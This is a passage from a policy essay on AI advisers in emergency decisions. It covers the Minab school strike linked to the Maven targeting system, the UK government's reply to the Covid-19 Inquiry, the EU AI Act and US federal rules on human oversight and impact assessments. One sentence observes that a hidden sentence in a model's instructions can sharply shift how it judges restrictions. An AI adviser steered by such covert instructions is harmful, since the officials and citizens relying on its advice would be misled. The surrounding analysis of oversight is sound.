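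The first half of the verdict has held up well. RAND found that more than three quarters of response products help officials follow events or coordinate their work, and these are mostly the fast, data-heavy tasks the review recommends.

Results from 2026 complicate the second half, because "trade-offs" covers both choosing how to weigh harms and applying weights someone else has chosen. In the hospital triage tests, some models applied a stated cost ratio well and others did not. A city could reasonably let a model that has passed such a test apply the city's own ratio to a forecast. Models are still a poor choice for setting the ratio, because one hidden sentence in their instructions can sharply change how they judge restrictions.

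Nobody has shown that models handle a new disease well, so the review's caution about unfamiliar situations should stand until somebody tests them on one. A test could give a model only the evidence available in the first weeks of a past outbreak, but it would be weak if the model's training data included the outcome.

### The school in Minab

Armed forces have used AI advice far faster than any city is likely to. In the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, a targeting system called Maven, made by Palantir, helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of about one every 86 seconds. Many teams can work at once, so the average doesn't show how long anyone spent on a given target.

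One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) cites press reports in which American officials blamed the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November.

The strike and the deaths are established, but AI's role in them is not. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's language model, Claude, at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

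A person's approval protects civilians only if that person has the time and the information to refuse. If the intelligence about the school was old, a person checking the recommendation against the same intelligence would have found nothing wrong. Civil advisers can reduce this risk with little effort by showing the date of the newest data behind each recommendation. Records of what the system displayed, who saw the warnings, and how long they had could help show whether over-reliance also played a part, but outsiders can't judge that until the Pentagon publishes the records.

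### What the UK Covid-19 Inquiry asked for

After an ordinary emergency, an inquiry can demand only the records that officials made. Several of Baroness Hallett's recommendations would require governments to write down costs while deciding, or to return to the legislature for permission. The UK Government replied in March 2026.

| Recommendation | The government's reply |
|---|---|
| Routinely publish scientific, economic and social advice during an emergency | Will publish papers from its scientific advisory group "as and when appropriate"; makes no specific promise on economic advice |
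| Make child rights impact assessments a legal requirement in England | No legislation "at this time" |
| Agree a framework for people most at risk from a disease or from the response to it, including equality impact assessments | Will review existing guidance and fill the gaps |
| End fast-track emergency regulations after about two months, and have ministers report to the legislature every two months | Both can be useful; governments should decide case by case |
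| Review the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, Britain's general emergency law | Agreed; due by March 2027 |

The reply on publication does not address the main problem, the unpublished economic advice. It promises only to keep improving guidance on who publishes what, and reserves the right to withhold advice after considering, among other things, "public opinion". The Inquiry had already allowed exceptions for national security, personal safety, commercial confidentiality and legal advice. A further exception may be justified when early advice is so uncertain that it would mislead people. But a government that can consider public opinion can withhold a figure because it is embarrassing, and a briefing like the Treasury's on the circuit breaker could again be kept private.

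### "A mechanical recitation of points"

An *impact assessment* is a written account, made before or soon after a decision, of who will be worse off because of it. A children's impact assessment would have required ministers to consider how closing schools affects pupils. The government says it values these assessments but sees no clear evidence that making them compulsory would help children, and fears they would become "a mechanical recitation of points".

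That fear is reasonable. Officials can fill in a form after they have made up their minds, and nobody has run a trial showing that compulsory assessments lead to better decisions about children. But the reply gives no evidence that they fail, either. It quotes the Inquiry's remark that many decision-makers may have felt they had too little time for a formal assessment, which supports making assessments compulsory equally well, because people who feel rushed drop whatever is optional.

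Mechanical recitation can also be useful. The blood-type check in Holmes's story was valuable because it didn't depend on anyone feeling thoughtful. The comparison is imperfect, because a blood type is a fact and the effect of a school closure on children is an estimate. But in March 2020 even a crude entry, such as one line on the Argentine school strikes, would have given ministers better information than they had.

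The government also takes the opposite view elsewhere in the same document. It is preparing to bring into force a legal duty on public bodies to consider how their strategic decisions affect people with fewer resources, because it thinks this could make such consideration routine. If so, it needs to explain why a legal duty to consider children would produce only recitation.

Timing is a more serious problem than recitation. When infections are doubling every three days, waiting a fortnight for a full assessment would do more harm than good. The Inquiry accepted this for equality assessments, which cover groups such as disabled people and ethnic minorities. It said governments that can't complete them in a crisis should reinstate them "as soon as possible". Without a deadline, that exception could last as long as the emergency. A better rule would require a short entry on the day of the decision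 and a full assessment within, say, three weeks, before officials decide whether to extend the measure.

The most promising commitment in the reply is to do work in advance. The health department plans to publish reviews of how well measures such as closures work, study the indirect harm they do to different groups, and prepare a set of options that includes ways of reducing that harm. An AI adviser could draw on this work on the first day of an outbreak, when nobody has time to produce it. The department has not yet shown that it will put figures on lost schooling or liberty. Through a national exercise like Pegasus, which rehearsed a pandemic in autumn 2025, it could test whether ministers use such figures.

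### Sunset clauses, case by case

Ministers in Britain can make emergency regulations in two main ways. Under the ordinary procedure, Parliament approves a draft before it takes effect. Under the faster one, regulations take effect at once and Parliament votes later. The Inquiry wants the ordinary procedure to be standard and regulations made under the faster one to expire, typically within two months.

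The regulations behind England's first lockdown in 2020 allowed it to run for six months, and MPs first voted on them in early May, more than five weeks after they took effect. The full lockdown lasted 69 days, so the Inquiry's proposed two-month clause would have forced ministers to ask Parliament again, and give their reasons, shortly before the lockdown ended.

The government replies that emergencies differ and that the right procedure is "a matter for the governments at that time". Emergencies do differ, but the recommendation already allows for that, because ministers could depart from the standard procedure if they met published criteria, and two months is only the typical limit. Leaving the choice to each government therefore adds little flexibility and gives up the default procedure. A sunset clause exists to restrain the government of the day, which may choose well but shouldn't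 be relied on to do so in the first week of an emergency, when it is frightened.

Ministers may avoid strict rules if they can use other laws instead. Emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act lapse after 30 days, or sooner if Parliament does not approve them, which is tighter than anything the Inquiry proposes. In 2020 ministers used other laws. The review due by March 2027 will consider whether to adjust the Act's safeguards to suit pandemics. Loosening them a little might lead to more scrutiny if it persuaded ministers to use the Act, provided that Parliament also stopped them from using less strict laws instead.

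### Europe's AI Act

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in 2024, regulates the AI tools themselves, whereas the rules described so far apply to decisions, whoever or whatever advised on them. The Act places its heaviest duties on systems it lists as high-risk, including those that sort emergency calls, dispatch ambulances or rank patients for emergency care.

The list sorts AI systems by purpose, and general advice to governments on public restrictions is not one of the purposes. It therefore does not seem to include an adviser that recommends closing a city's schools. A program that decides which ambulance leaves first would face strict rules, but a chatbot that helped a mayor confine 400,000 people probably would not.

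For listed systems, the Act requires human oversight. Suppliers must design a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also enable those people to stay aware of automation bias. Organisations that use the system must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority.

Awareness alone probably won't achieve much, as the last of Vicente and Matute's experiments with warnings suggests. The power to override a system is more useful, but only to someone who has time to use it and independent information to compare with the system's advice.

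Public bodies must also complete a *fundamental rights impact assessment* before they first use most listed systems. They have to describe how and how often they will use the system, which groups it may affect, what harm it could do to them, who will oversee it, and what happens if things go wrong. Because the assessment is due when a city adopts the tool, the city would normally do it in calm conditions, and an emergency can't easily displace it. But the assessment covers only harm done by the tool, so a city could fully assess its dispatch software without considering the harm a curfew would do.

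European data protection law comes closer to requiring an assessment of the measure itself. An authority that wants to monitor people on a large scale must first assess whether the monitoring is necessary and proportionate. If the invented city were in Europe, this requirement would cover the phone tracking but not the school closure.

Under the AI Act, national authorities may let an organisation use a high-risk system for a limited time before its formal checks are complete, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life and health. If there is an imminent threat to life, police and civil protection authorities may start using the system and ask for permission during or after its use, "without undue delay". If permission is refused, they must stop at once and discard everything the system produced.

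Discarding the output protects people whose data the system has processed, but it can't reverse an evacuation. Read literally, the rule could also require authorities to destroy evidence an inquiry would need to learn why officials ordered the evacuation. Authorities could avoid this by sealing one copy for investigators, if lawmakers allowed it.

The rule on live facial recognition in public places sets a firmer deadline. Police may use it for a few purposes, such as preventing an imminent threat to life. In an urgent case they may start without approval, but they must request approval within 24 hours. A fixed number of hours is easier to enforce than "undue delay", particularly against officials who are exhausted and believe they are saving lives.

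The ban on most live facial recognition has applied since February 2025. The duties for listed high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027. An authority buying a dispatch tool now can therefore expect about another year without the duties on oversight and rights assessments. The Act doesn't cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not have applied to Maven even in Europe.

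### American rules and their waivers

In the United States, the main federal rules come from the White House Office of Management and Budget. Its memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, monitor it, train its operators, keep suitable human oversight and write an impact assessment. They had a year to comply.

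The American assessment covers the system's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of its data, its costs, and its possible effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. As in Europe, though, it assesses only the AI system itself. An official could also argue that a chatbot was only one source among several, and so not a "principal basis" for the decision.

An agency's chief AI officer may waive any of these requirements for a particular system after finding, in writing, that meeting the requirement would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would be an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. In an emergency, almost any agency could claim such an obstacle. But the officer must track the waiver, report it to the budget office within 30 days and review it every year, and the agency must publish a summary.

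This is a better design for emergencies than an exception that takes effect silently. Officials can act the same day, and the public can later see which safeguard they dropped and why. It would be better still if waivers ended automatically, since a yearly review is slow compared with an outbreak.

The memorandum binds only federal agencies and excludes national security systems. It doesn't cover a county health director deciding on a quarantine, or an emergency manager who works alone and uses a chatbot. Some states have their own rules, but the offices with the fewest staff are the least able to write assessments without help.

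### Paperwork that a machine can write

AI makes the British government's objection stronger than it was in 2020, because officials who dislike an assessment no longer have to recite the points themselves. A chatbot can write twenty fluent pages on children's rights in a minute, with every heading filled in, and nobody has to read them. Emergency managers already use language models for paperwork. Greenberg and Anderson mention one jurisdiction that cut its spending on contractors for a document-heavy process by more than 90%.

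That is a good use of AI for grant forms. But an official might notice a cost while writing an impact assessment, and a tool that removes the effort of writing may make that less likely. The tool could still help by listing what the official's own first draft had left out. Experiments have used a similar order, in which people made a first judgement before seeing the AI's, but nobody has tried it with impact assessments.

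A rule can also require details that fluent text doesn't supply. For the invented city's school closure, the record could be four lines long: the number of pupils and days, the cost estimate the officials used, the probability below which they would reopen the schools, and the name of the person who will check on a stated date. An AI adviser can propose each entry, but an official has to sign it and can later be asked about it. If the probability falls below the recorded figure and the schools are still closed, anyone reading the record can see that the officials have either changed their minds about the costs or stopped considering them.
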